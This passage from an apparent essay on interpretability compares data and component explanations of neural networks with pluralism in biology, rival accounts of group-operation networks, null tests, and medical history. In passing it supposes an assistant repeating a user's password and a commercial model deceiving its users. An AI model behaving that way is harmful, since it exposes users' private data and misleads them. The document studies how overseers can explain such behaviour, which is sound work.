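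Marr's scheme leaves out the training history, but Craver's can include it. Miłkowski describes a form of integration that Craver and the philosopher Lindley Darden identified. It connects mechanisms that work on different timescales, such as colour vision and the development that shaped it. Mechanistic data attribution does this by connecting a head that works in milliseconds with a training run that lasts days or weeks.

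### Where brains and networks differ

AI researchers already use the three types of experiment in Craver's account. They record activations while a model performs a task, delete attention heads, and strengthen activations to see whether a behaviour increases. As in neuroscience, an active component may be only a by-product, and deleting a component may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the component's function.

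But researchers can do these experiments far more cleanly on a network than on an animal. They can read every weight, record every activation and make exact copies. Bliss and Lømo worked with rabbits that differed from one another and changed from hour to hour. An interpretability researcher can run the same prompt through two copies of a model, one with a single attention head removed, and be sure that nothing else differed at the outset.

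Complete access to a system's parts does not by itself explain the system. Neuroscientists mapped all the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and the connections between them, but He and colleagues point out that the map alone was not enough to explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. A model's weights contain more than that map because they include the exact strength of every connection, but they still don't show which algorithm, in Marr's sense, the connections carry out, or what the algorithm is for.

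The other major difference is that AI researchers can restart training from the same random weights with some of the data removed. Neuroscientists can raise two similar mice in different conditions, but they can't rerun one mouse's life with a single experience removed. This gives AI researchers a better experiment for connecting a mechanism with its history than any in the study of LTP. So far, they have used it to trace attention heads only in small models. Outside inspectors who may only send prompts have less access to the model than a neuroscientist has to a rat, and they can't run this experiment.

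## When do biologists keep several explanations side by side?

Craver's mosaic mainly joins explanations of how an existing brain works. Biologists who study animal behaviour also ask how an animal came to behave as it does, and since the 1960s they have argued about how the two kinds of explanation are related. Some treat them as answers to separate questions, while others think neither is adequate without the other.

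### Why a warbler flew south

Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asks why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began its migration on the night of 25 August. He lists four causes and considers them equally legitimate:

1. Warblers eat insects, so this one would have starved if it had stayed for the winter.
2. Its species had evolved a genetic constitution that makes the birds respond to certain signals from the environment. A screech owl nesting next to it lacked this constitution and stayed where it was.
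3. The days had become short enough to make the bird ready to migrate.
4. A mass of cold air arrived on 25 August, and the drop in temperature set the bird off.

The shorter days and the cold air are proximate causes, which act directly on the individual bird. The lack of winter food and the genetic constitution are ultimate causes, which natural selection built into the species over thousands of generations. Mayr also puts the contrast in terms of DNA, saying that functional biologists study how an organism decodes its genetic programme and evolutionary biologists study how the programme came to be what it is.

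He thought that biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by keeping the two apart. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes its legs grow at any age, even when it is much too young to live on land. But his experiment shows what triggers the growth, not why frogs evolved to grow legs, so it isn't evidence against the earlier explanation.

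Mayr held that a complete understanding of almost any biological phenomenon requires both proximate and ultimate causes. Two unconnected answers, one for each kind of cause, could meet this requirement. Likewise, finding the attention heads behind a model's behaviour does not refute an explanation that traces the behaviour to training data.

### Four questions about a bird and a model

In 1963 Niko Tinbergen set out the aims of ethology, which he defined as the biological study of behaviour. According to Verhulst and Bolhuis (2010), he took three questions from Julian Huxley, about causation, survival value and evolution, and added a fourth about the development of the individual. Biologists now often call the four questions mechanism, function, evolution and development.

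| Question | About the warbler | Nearest question about an induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How do short days and cold air make the bird leave? | Which heads complete a repeated name, and how? |
| Development | How does a young bird come to respond to these signals? | When did the head form, and which documents shaped it? |
| Function | How does leaving help the bird to survive? | How much does the head improve the model's predictions? |
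| Evolution | How did migration arise among the bird's ancestors? | No clear counterpart |

Component explanations describe the mechanism. Like the cold air, the words of a prompt trigger a mechanism that is already in place. Training explanations resemble answers about development, and so do data explanations, since an animal's experiences help shape it.

Function is a looser match. Induction heads help a model predict repetitive text, which is presumably why training strengthens them. But attention heads don't reproduce, so this benefit differs from a trait's survival value, which comes from helping animals leave more offspring.

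Of Tinbergen's questions, the one about evolution fits neural networks worst. A warbler inherits its genes, but engineers usually start each new model's weights from random numbers, even though they reuse designs and data from earlier models. One could instead compare evolution with training. In Mayr's terms, running a model on a prompt would then be like decoding a programme, and training would be the history that produced the programme, so a training explanation would be about ultimate causes. In Tinbergen's scheme, the same explanation is about development, which biologists usually count as proximate. Both comparisons have some merit, because training keeps what works, as natural selection does, but within the lifetime of a single network. The biological labels therefore don't determine whether an overseer needs to know a model's training history.

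### Development and evolution affect each other

Two questions can be distinct even though the processes they concern are closely linked. In an example from Mayr's paper, a young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, yet seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, without ever having seen one. A newly hatched gosling accepts the first moving object it can follow as its parent. Cowbirds evolved to recognise their own species without learning, while goslings evolved to learn what to follow, so a biologist studying how either bird develops has to know how much of this recognition is inherited and how much is learned.

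Development also affects evolution, because natural selection can act only on the variants that development produces. Animals also change the environment in which selection acts on their descendants, as beavers do by building dams. Biologists call this niche construction. Fifty years after Mayr's paper, *Cause and effect in biology revisited* linked his distinction to current disputes about niche construction, cooperation, and the relation between evolution and development. Most biologists still accepted the distinction, with good and bad results. One danger is that someone who classifies development as a proximate cause will see no reason to look for its effects on evolution.

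Beer (2020), in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*, reports that Tinbergen wanted ethologists to give equal attention to each of his four questions and to integrating them. Taborsky (2014) attributes the questions' five decades of influence partly to a misunderstanding of Tinbergen's article.

Something similar happens when a model trains. What the model learns from a document depends on which heads have already formed, and those heads depend on earlier documents. Language models also generate some of the text on which later models train, which is roughly comparable to niche construction.

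### Bees, ants and an actual colony

Mitchell develops her integrative pluralism using the example of division of labour among social insects, whose workers specialise in different tasks. Biologists can ask all four of Tinbergen's questions about this behaviour: why it evolved several times, how it benefits a colony, how it develops in individual workers, and which hormones or signals trigger it. In 1988 the biologist Paul Sherman argued that hypotheses compete only if they answer the same question.

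Mitchell rejects the view that biologists working on different questions can ignore one another, which she calls isolationist pluralism. It assumes that each question can be answered independently of the others. If the process behind one answer affects the process behind another, a biologist who considers only her own question may get even that one wrong. The retraining experiments with induction heads support this, because the effect of deleting documents became clear only when researchers followed the head through training.

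Mitchell agrees that biologists need several models, but for a different reason. Each model is idealised: it isolates one cause and describes what would happen if nothing else interfered. One model explains the division of labour in a bee colony by genetic differences between workers. For example, a bee that begins to fan the nest at a slightly lower temperature than her sisters will end up doing much of the fanning, without any bee directing the work. A model of learning might instead treat all the workers as genetically identical. The two models don't contradict each other, because each describes a situation in which the other's cause is absent.

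In an actual colony, genes, learning, age, and conditions inside and outside the nest all operate together. To explain that colony, a biologist has to work out how these causes combine, and explanations of how they combine do compete. Mitchell thinks there is only one true integrated explanation for honeybees, and another for leafcutter ants.

Ants divide their labour much as bees do, but the explanation is probably different. Ant colonies usually have negligible genetic diversity, so the model based on genetic differences often doesn't apply to them, although in 1999 researchers found an ant species with nearly as much diversity as honeybees. Mitchell therefore doubts that a general theory of the division of labour would hold up, though she still wants explanations to be integrated in each case. Similarly, if one language model reveals a password by copying it from the conversation and another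 by recalling it from its training data, an integrated explanation of the first would be little help in explaining the second.

Mitchell distinguishes three ways of combining models:

- **A fixed rule.** Physicists add electromagnetic and gravitational forces as vectors. This works when causes are independent, but many biological causes are not. Slime mould amoebae live separately while they have enough food. When food runs short, tens of thousands of them gather into one body, which grows a stalk and releases spores. Nobody could predict this by adding up what single amoebae do.
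- **A joint model of a few causes.** Some ecologists explained food webs by the effects of predators and others by the supply of resources. Later researchers put both into one model.
- **A detailed account of one case.** A model of Lake Erie combines invading zebra mussels, phosphorus, toxic pollution and fishing with dozens of groups of organisms. Its method may not carry over to any other lake.

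Mechanistic data attribution resembles a joint model of a few causes, because it links one type of attention head to the training documents that contributed to it. A full account of why a commercial model deceives its users would probably be more like the Lake Erie project and take a lot of work.

Biologists still use separate approaches to study insect societies. In *The evolution of eusociality*, Kreider and Pen identify three that they regard as different but complementary. One explains why some individuals evolve not to reproduce, another explains how specialisation emerges, and the third draws on evolutionary developmental biology. Fields can also work together productively without integration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evolutionary game theory, where they have done so while keeping their own concepts and methods. It adds that philosophers have yet to establish what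 integration involves in practice and when it succeeds.

### Researchers who sort causes differently

Mitchell's proposal works only if the separate models can fit together. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that in research on human behaviour they often can't. *Knowledge for What?* (Longino 2012) compares several approaches to studying behaviour such as aggression.

Behaviour geneticists study antisocial behaviour by comparing relatives, while social researchers compare environments. One study of 331 pairs of twins raised together and 71 raised apart estimated the heritability of antisocial behaviour at 0.8, meaning that genetic differences account for 80 per cent of the variation in that population. Estimates from twin studies as a whole range from 0 to 0.84. In a study of environments, 13.5 per cent of 416 adults who had suffered abuse as children had a diagnosis of antisocial personality,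 compared with 7.1 per cent of 283 adults with no record of abuse.

Biologists cannot combine these results by giving genes 80 per cent of the credit and dividing the rest between abuse and other experiences, because the approaches define "environment" differently. Longino shows this with a grid of eight types of cause, including single genes, the whole genome, conditions in the womb, brain structure, family life and social class, and marks which of them each approach can detect. Behaviour geneticists separate genes from everything else, so they count conditions in the womb as part of the environment. Social researchers exclude these conditions from the environment and treat them as biological background that averages out across the people they study. Adding up the two groups' results could therefore count some causes twice and miss others.

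Developmental systems theory avoids this problem by covering the whole grid. Longino thinks something like it is probably correct, but researchers can't test it as a whole because they would have to measure every factor and every interaction at once. She concludes that several partial accounts can all be correct, and that people should choose between them according to what they want to do. For instance, research on social environments helps people compare social programmes, while neurobiology gives clues to how brain structures and processes are related.

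In *Pluralism, social action and the causal space of human behavior* (Tabery, Preda and Longino, 2014), the philosopher James Tabery defends integrating different approaches, using depression as his example. Researchers had linked depression to genes by studying families and to stress by studying life events. Molecular geneticists then found a gene that affects how brain cells reabsorb the chemical serotonin, and neurobiologists linked its short form to stronger responses to fear in one region of the brain. The gene alone explained 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in a related personality trait. But in a study that combined genes with stress, people with two short copies and at least four stressful events had about a 40 per cent chance of an episode of major depression. Each approach had used results from the others, and none had become redundant.

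Longino replies in the same exchange that integration requires accepting partiality. She illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000 people, of whom 100 have some condition and 170 have been exposed to a harmful environment.

| | With the condition | Without it | Share with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, gene variant 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Exposed, gene variant 2 | 20 | 50 | 29% |
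| Not exposed, variant 1 | 15 | 400 | 4% |
| Not exposed, variant 2 | 15 | 400 | 4% |

The gene affects only people who were exposed, so an explanation that treated genes and environment separately would miss an important interaction. The combined explanation is still incomplete, because it doesn't account for the 30 people who have the condition without exposure or the 100 who were exposed and stayed well.

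An integrated explanation can also be wrong. By 2014, dozens of studies had tried to replicate the depression result, some successfully and others not, and two of the three analyses that pooled them were negative. If the link between the gene and stress is not real, the explanation fails no matter how well it connects four fields.

In *Studying Human Behavior*, a review of Longino's later book on the subject, Potochnik finds a tension in Longino's position. Longino says the approaches are incommensurable, meaning there is no common measure for comparing them, but she also wants researchers to take more notice of each other's findings. Potochnik suggests that looking at the same behaviour through each approach in turn may itself be a kind of integration.

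Interpretability researchers face a milder version of Longino's problem when one data attribution method treats the order of the training documents as a cause and another averages over it. Unlike researchers who study human aggression, they can agree on what to hold fixed and rerun the experiment.

### Dividing the credit for a joint result

Even if researchers agreed on how to sort the causes, they could not always give each one its share. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explains why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), using the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man lays the bricks and his partner only mixes mortar for him, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks tells us nothing about who built how much of the wall.

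The simplest arithmetic version is a product, such as an output of $3 \times 2 = 6$. Setting either factor to zero reduces the output by 6, so the two losses add up to 12, twice the output. The result also depends on what counts as removing a factor, since one could equally well replace it with 1, which leaves the other factor unchanged.

| A removed factor becomes | Loss without the 3 | Loss without the 2 | Sum of the losses | Loss without both | Shapley values |
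|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 3 and 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 and 2 |

The Shapley values add up to the loss when both factors are missing because the method splits their joint effect evenly. That may be a fair way to divide credit, but it doesn't show how much of the joint effect each factor produced.

Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by explaining differences between individuals instead of the trait itself. In the analysis of variance, they write an individual's deviation from the average as

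$$Y - \mu = (G - \mu) + (E - \mu) + GE + e$$

Here $Y$ is the individual's measurement, such as a plant's height, and $\mu$ is the population average. $G$ is the average for individuals with the same genes, and $E$ is the average for those in the same environment. $GE$ is what the combination of genes and environment adds to their separate effects, and $e$ is random error.

Lewontin objects that the equation only appears to separate the causes, because $G$ depends on which environments are common and $E$ depends on which genes are common. Suppose two types of plant are equally tall at the normal temperature, but each degree of warming makes one type 1 cm taller and the other 1 cm shorter. Both types are equally common, and the temperature is equally often 1 degree below normal, normal, or 1 degree above. The two types then have the same average height, and the average height of all plants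 is the same at every temperature. The analysis therefore gives genes and temperature no separate effect, although both affect height.

Keeping the temperature constant can also make plants vary more. When the temperature changes, the variance in height, which is the average squared deviation, is $\frac{4}{6}$, or about 0.67. If a gardener keeps every plant 1 degree above normal, half of them are 1 cm taller than average and half are 1 cm shorter, so the variance rises to 1. To predict this, the gardener needs to know how each type responds to each temperature, which geneticists call its norm of reaction.

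Lewontin's practical aim was to refute the belief that a highly heritable trait is hard to change. A trait can have a heritability of 1 in some population and still respond to a new environment, as when a special diet prevents the harm from an inherited metabolic disorder. Northcott extends the criticism, arguing that analysis of variance is poorly suited to measuring the strength of causes, and proposes another measure. Taylor (2006), in *Supplementary Electronic Materials for Heritability and Heterogeneity*, complains that Lewontin's examples blur the line between statistical effects and measurable factors, but this complaint concerns how Lewontin illustrates the difficulty.

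Many causes of a language model's behaviour work only in combination, so their contributions can't be separated and added up. Suppose that a previous-token head and an induction head together raise a model's score for "Jordan" by 3 points. Deleting either head removes all 3 points, so the two measured effects add up to 6. If the induction head could not have formed without certain documents, training without them would lose the same 3 points again. It would make no sense to report that half of the behaviour comes from the data and half from the components, because the data acts through the components.

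Separate scores are still useful for predicting what happens if a developer removes one document or one head and changes nothing else. They don't show what would happen if she removed several at once, or removed one from a model with different training data.

Heritability also has a counterpart in interpretability, where knowing why models differ isn't enough to know which interventions would work on them. Suppose ten models share an architecture and differ in how often they refuse requests only because their developers fine-tuned them on different data. A developer may still be able to change how often all ten refuse by altering their activations, without new data.

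### What makes them all explanations?

A pluralist who accepts all these kinds of explanation faces a dilemma, which Rice and Rohwer discuss in *How to Reconcile a Unified Account of Explanation with Explanatory Diversity* and credit to the philosopher Christopher Pincock. If no set of features unites all explanations, it is unclear what makes any of them an explanation, but if some set does, pluralism seems to be false.

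The leading proposal for what all explanations have in common is that each shows how the outcome would have been different if something else had changed. *Counterfactuals and Explanatory Pluralism* (Khalifa, Doble and Millson, 2020) raises several objections to this as an account of all explanations, but the proposal fits the kinds that matter most in interpretability. A component explanation implies what the model would have predicted without a certain head, and a data explanation implies how the head would have formed without certain documents.

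Rice and Rohwer reply that explanation is a cluster concept: several different combinations of features are each enough to make something an explanation, but no single feature is necessary. "Game" is a familiar example. Chess has rules and a winner, and throwing a ball against a wall may have neither, but both are games. Pluralists can therefore have a unified account of explanation without requiring every explanation to have the same features. However, if the list of sufficient combinations is too permissive, almost anything will count as an explanation.

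A simpler reply may be enough for data and component explanations. Even if all explanations must show what would have changed the outcome, they can still cite different causes and answer different questions. The second half of the dilemma is a problem only for pluralists who deny that explanations share any essential feature, and we can keep data and component explanations side by side without denying that.

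Pluralism does not make every pair of explanations compatible, though. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, accept that explanations of a neural network can coexist when they have different goals or simplify the network in different ways. They count two explanations as incompatible if they share the same goal and type of simplification but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

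## What should be done when two explanations of one behaviour conflict?

Two explanations of the same behaviour can differ without conflicting. If an assistant repeats a user's password, one researcher may trace this to an attention head and another to repetitive training documents, and both can be right because they answer different questions. But suppose one researcher concludes that the assistant copied the password from the conversation, while another concludes that it recalled the password from its training data without using the conversation. These are conflicting answers to the same question, so at least one is wrong.

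Pluralists can accept both the explanation that cites the head and the one that cites the documents, but pluralism gives them no reason to accept both copying and recall. Disagreements between feature attribution methods are often harmless too, because the methods approximate the model over different neighbourhoods. Researchers who reverse-engineer a network usually want to know which algorithm it runs, and their answers can directly contradict each other.

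### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues fixed the question and the type of simplification, then tested whether the field's own standards would leave only one explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They asked which logic gates the network uses to compute its answer, and which neurons act as those gates.

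A network can compute XOR in several ways. It can check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. It can also check whether the first input is on without the second, or the second without the first. These two methods always give the same output through different intermediate steps. When both inputs are on, one of the two checks in the first method is true, while both checks in the second are false. Someone who can see inside the network might therefore expect to find out which method it uses.

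Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations of a network in the two ways interpretability researchers usually do. Starting from circuits, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. On average, they found 536 ways to read each one's neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations, or 45,543 in total. Starting from algorithms, they took two candidates and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both candidates passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

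For example, a hypothetical neuron that adds its two inputs, each 0 or 1, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. Anyone who counts 1 and 2 as "on" will read it as an OR gate, and anyone who counts only 2 as "on" will read it as an AND gate. Some of the conflict comes from insisting on describing the neuron as a logic gate, because "this neuron adds its inputs" covers both readings. That doesn't help with the 85 circuits, where the explanations differ about which parts of the network produce the behaviour.

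When Méloux and colleagues increased the neurons per hidden layer from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. These are undercounts because the researchers left out the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

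Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can search a language model this way, so the results don't show how many rival explanations a commercial model has. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

Méloux and colleagues don't insist on a unique explanation. If an explanation predicts what the model will do and helps people control it, that may be enough, provided researchers state what they want it for. Researchers who want uniqueness will need stricter tests. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to one explanation in these experiments, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues think it more promising to require that an explanation account for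 all of the network's states, including the parts it leaves out, or that it pass several independent kinds of test. They also acknowledge that uniqueness may be unachievable. Classical mechanics similarly has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which make the same predictions but differ in what they treat as basic.

### Two accounts of the same networks

In one dispute, three teams studied the same type of network and task. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group. For example, the hours on a clock form a group in which 9 and 5 combine to make 2, because five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

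There are at least two ways to do this sum without ordinary addition. One uses rotations. Each hour stands for a turn of 30 degrees, so turning by 9 hours and then by 5 leaves the hand at 2. To test a candidate answer $c$, turn the hand back by $c$ hours and see how close it is to the top. A suitable score for the sum of $a$ and $b$ is

$$\text{score}(c) = 2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{12}(a + b - c)\right)$$

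This gives 2 for the right answer, about 1.73 for an answer one hour off, and −2 for an answer on the opposite side of the clock.

The other way uses remainders. When divided by 3, 9 and 5 leave remainders of 0 and 2, so their sum leaves 2. When divided by 4, each leaves 1, so their sum again leaves 2. The only hour on the clock that leaves 2 in both cases is 2 o'clock.

The disputed networks learned a harder group, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Combining two reorderings means doing one after the other, and the result depends on which comes first. A matrix can represent a reordering, much as a rotation represents an hour. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network extends the rotation method to more dimensions by storing such matrices for its two inputs, multiplying them, and scoring every candidate answer by how well it undoes the product.

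The evidence was good. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and removing the rest did not hurt its performance. Removing the part of the activations that matched the product in the more important family made the network perform worse than random guessing.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found a different algorithm. In their account, the network sorts reorderings into sets called cosets, which have the same role as the remainders. One coset contains every reordering that puts object 1 in position 5. A neuron adds one number for each of the two inputs, and the numbers cancel out exactly when the combined reordering belongs to the neuron's coset. If the neuron fires, that coset is ruled out. With 25 cosets, one for each object in each position, the answer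 can be found by elimination.

The vast majority of neurons in their 228 networks gave almost the same value to every reordering in a coset, which the matrix account had not predicted. The team found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest, one-dimensional case, and argued that the coset account fitted the rest of the earlier evidence equally well. Both teams had asked which algorithm these networks use, so pluralism could not reconcile their answers.

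Stander and colleagues then changed the networks in ways that should have distinctive effects if cosets were the right explanation, and got the results they expected. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, got much the same results when they made the same changes to networks trained on a clock with 53 hours. Those networks cannot have been using cosets, because 53 is prime and so its hours can't be sorted by remainders in this way.

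| Change to the network | Accuracy on reorderings (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on a 53-hour clock (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the stored numbers for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the activation function by the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

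The experiments could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was only weak evidence for it, because networks that work differently also pass them.

### What the unifying account explained

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. On a clock, turning by a whole number of hours moves the hour marks onto one another. Similarly, the matrices in these networks shuffle a small set of points. In the commonest case there are five, evenly spaced in four-dimensional space. The number that a neuron gives to an input $g$ is

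$$w(g) = a^\top \rho(g)\, b$$

where $\rho(g)$ is the matrix for the reordering $g$, $b$ is one of the points and $a$ is a fixed direction. Chughtai and colleagues were right that this number comes from a matrix. Stander and colleagues were right that it is constant on certain sets, because every reordering that moves $b$ to the same place gives the same result. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron with both properties must have this form.

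Wu and colleagues also explain how the neurons work together, which the earlier accounts had left vague. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the network multiplies matrices using neurons that can only add numbers and cut off negative values. The coset account allows many choices of numbers that cancel in the right places, including some that would make the network perform badly. According to Wu and colleagues, the network has one or more neurons for each ordered pair of points, and the contributions of all the pairs add up to the right answer.

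This explained a puzzling result in the first paper. Chughtai and colleagues had expected families of matrices with the same dimension to be equally easy to learn, but the 50 networks they trained learned one four-dimensional family much more often than another. The family learned more often needs only 5 points, and so $5^2 = 25$ neurons, while the other needs 10 points and 100 neurons. Across all the families, the fewer points a family needs, the more often networks learn it. Wu and colleagues already knew the result, so explaining it is less impressive than predicting it would have been, but they didn't need an extra assumption.

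They could also explain an oddity that Stander and colleagues had counted against the matrix account. The networks' activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Replacing it with the absolute value makes the networks better. One can write

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \frac{x + |x|}{2}$$

and when the contributions of all the pairs are added together, the $x$ terms cancel. Only $|x|/2$ matters, so using $|x|$ roughly doubles the network's scores and makes it more confident in answers that were already right.

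### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues then used each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network, on the principle that anyone who understands how it works should be able to guarantee something about it without trying every input. Their method has four steps:

1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which it prefers the right answer to any other.
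3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must get all of these right.

Under the new account, the second step takes little computation. In the ideal network, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, whatever the problem. On a clock, for example, answering 3 to 9 + 5 would get the same score as answering 8 to 3 + 4, because each is one hour too late. One run of the ideal network is therefore enough to find the margin for all 14,400 pairs of reorderings.

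Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them. The proofs took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds to try every pair. Using the coset account, they could not guarantee an accuracy above zero for any network. They don't treat that as a refutation, because they had to translate an informal explanation into a proof and may have made some needlessly pessimistic choices.

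Wu and colleagues' own account also failed to guarantee anything for about half the networks. They looked more closely at these and found that many departed from the account. In some, the direction $a$ varied between neurons, and these networks also performed worse. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had described, so without attempting the proofs, Wu and colleagues might have believed that they understood every one.

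The new account is more unified than either predecessor, but it fully explains only about half the networks. It also joins two component explanations, which is narrower than integration. It helps explain which matrices training tends to produce, but it doesn't trace them to particular training examples.

### Convincing explanations of random networks

When two explanations conflict, neither may have any real support. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a great many places without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

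*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI. Like sparse autoencoders and feature attribution, circuit discovery and causal abstraction can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper's remedy begins with a null test, in which researchers apply the same method to networks that lack the mechanism they are looking for, such as copies with random weights. If $n$ of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

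$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + n}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the real one has to beat them all for the p-value to fall below the usual limit of 0.05.

In one test, researchers trained simple classifiers to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, using the activations of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer. But classifiers trained on 100 random versions of BERT also did well, and the real model was not significantly better at any layer. For parts of speech, only the real model's middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. The other layers may still contain information about grammar, since much of it is already available from the words themselves. A different model, tested on the location of places, did pass in its final layers, so the test doesn't reject everything.

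Two incompatible explanations may both pass a null test, so passing doesn't settle the conflict between them. The paper gives the example of a model with one input, $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit containing only $A$ reproduces every output, and so does a circuit containing only $B$. The two circuits are equally small and the model is symmetrical, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

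An experiment can distinguish between the explanations. If researchers set $X$ to 0 and force $A$ to be 1, the model outputs 1, but someone who believes that only $B$ matters would predict 0. Forcing $B$ to be 1 refutes the explanation that only $A$ matters in the same way, so the only explanation left is that the model uses both. More experiments like these can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

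While more than one explanation still fits, the paper recommends that researchers report all of them, or at least a range, along with their uncertainty. The paper is also pluralist about aims, so people are free to choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Once they have chosen, how good an explanation is becomes a matter of fact, although several may tie for best.

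### Which conflicts need settling?

Researchers should start with null tests, which take the least work and may eliminate one of the explanations. If both survive, researchers should look for an intervention for which the two predict different results. The history of the coset account suggests working out what the rival explanation predicts before running the experiment. Stander and colleagues chose sensible interventions, but a different algorithm would have produced most of the same results.

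A unifying account is worth the effort when both sides have findings that hold up and neither can explain the other's. This was true of the reordering networks. Their neurons had both the matrix and the coset properties, so no experiment could have ruled either out, and the mistake was to treat one property as the whole algorithm. But it took three teams to get this far with networks that have one hidden layer and so few possible inputs that a computer can check them all in about two seconds. An overseer can't expect a unifying account for each disputed behaviour of a commercial model.

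An overseer often doesn't need to resolve the conflict. If two researchers disagree about whether head $A$ or head $B$ makes an assistant repeat passwords, the company should restrict the assistant either way. The disagreement matters if the company wants to repair the model by deleting a head. If each head can produce this behaviour alone, the assistant will still repeat passwords through $B$ after the company deletes $A$. The overseer therefore has to reconsider whether the conflict needs resolving when the decision changes.

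Two explanations that both imply a repair is safe don't settle whether it is, because they may be only two of the thousands that fit the behaviour, and others might imply that the repair is unsafe. Testing the repaired model directly would be better evidence than a third explanation.

Méloux and colleagues describe a debate in which the disagreement depended on what people wanted to use an explanation for. Critics of one method for finding concepts in activations pointed out that its interventions could work through normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent how the model operates. Its defenders replied that the explanations still let people predict and control the model. That reply is good enough for a developer who only wants to steer the model, but it doesn't help an investigator who needs to know what the model was doing before anyone intervened.

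## When have partial explanations been enough to act on?

People who oversee AI models often have to act before anyone has settled which explanation of a behaviour is right. Doctors have faced the same problem for centuries. Campaner observes in *Explaining Disease* that different kinds of explanation can relate differently to our ability to predict an illness and reduce its harm. Some remedies worked long before anyone knew why, and the Royal Navy lost one of them by trusting a wrong explanation.

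### Cholera, aspirin and scurvy

In the 1850s most doctors blamed cholera on bad air. The London physician John Snow thought that people caught it by swallowing something in dirty water. Two companies supplied water to the same parts of south London, often through pipes in the same street. One drew its water from the Thames at Battersea, among the city's sewage, and the other had moved its intake upstream in 1852. In the first seven weeks of the 1854 epidemic, Snow found 315 deaths per 10,000 houses among customers of the company that used the Battersea water and 37 per 10,000 among customers of the other.

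Snow could not say what the "something" was. Filippo Pacini described the bacterium that same year, but few people noticed until Robert Koch's work in the 1880s. This gap in knowledge didn't matter for choosing between the two companies, but it did for questions Snow's comparison couldn't answer, such as whether a clear but unfamiliar water supply was safe. Bacteriologists could later investigate that by examining a sample.

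Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Doctors knew that it relieved pain and fever, and that was enough reason to prescribe it. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and fever. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, so his discovery helped explain why aspirin can cause stomach bleeding. The explanation was still incomplete, and it didn't reveal the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Researchers linked the syndrome to aspirin around 1980 by comparing children who had it with children who didn't.

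The scurvy case went worse. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six pairs of sick sailors different remedies, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Navy issued lemon juice from 1795, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships. Many people assumed that the acid prevented the disease. In the 1860s the Navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, which are just as acidic but contain much less vitamin C, and the way it prepared and stored the juice destroyed a good part of that. Few noticed, because steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop. Then the crews of a British Arctic expedition developed scurvy in 1875–76 despite having lime juice, and some experts began to doubt that citrus fruit had ever prevented it.

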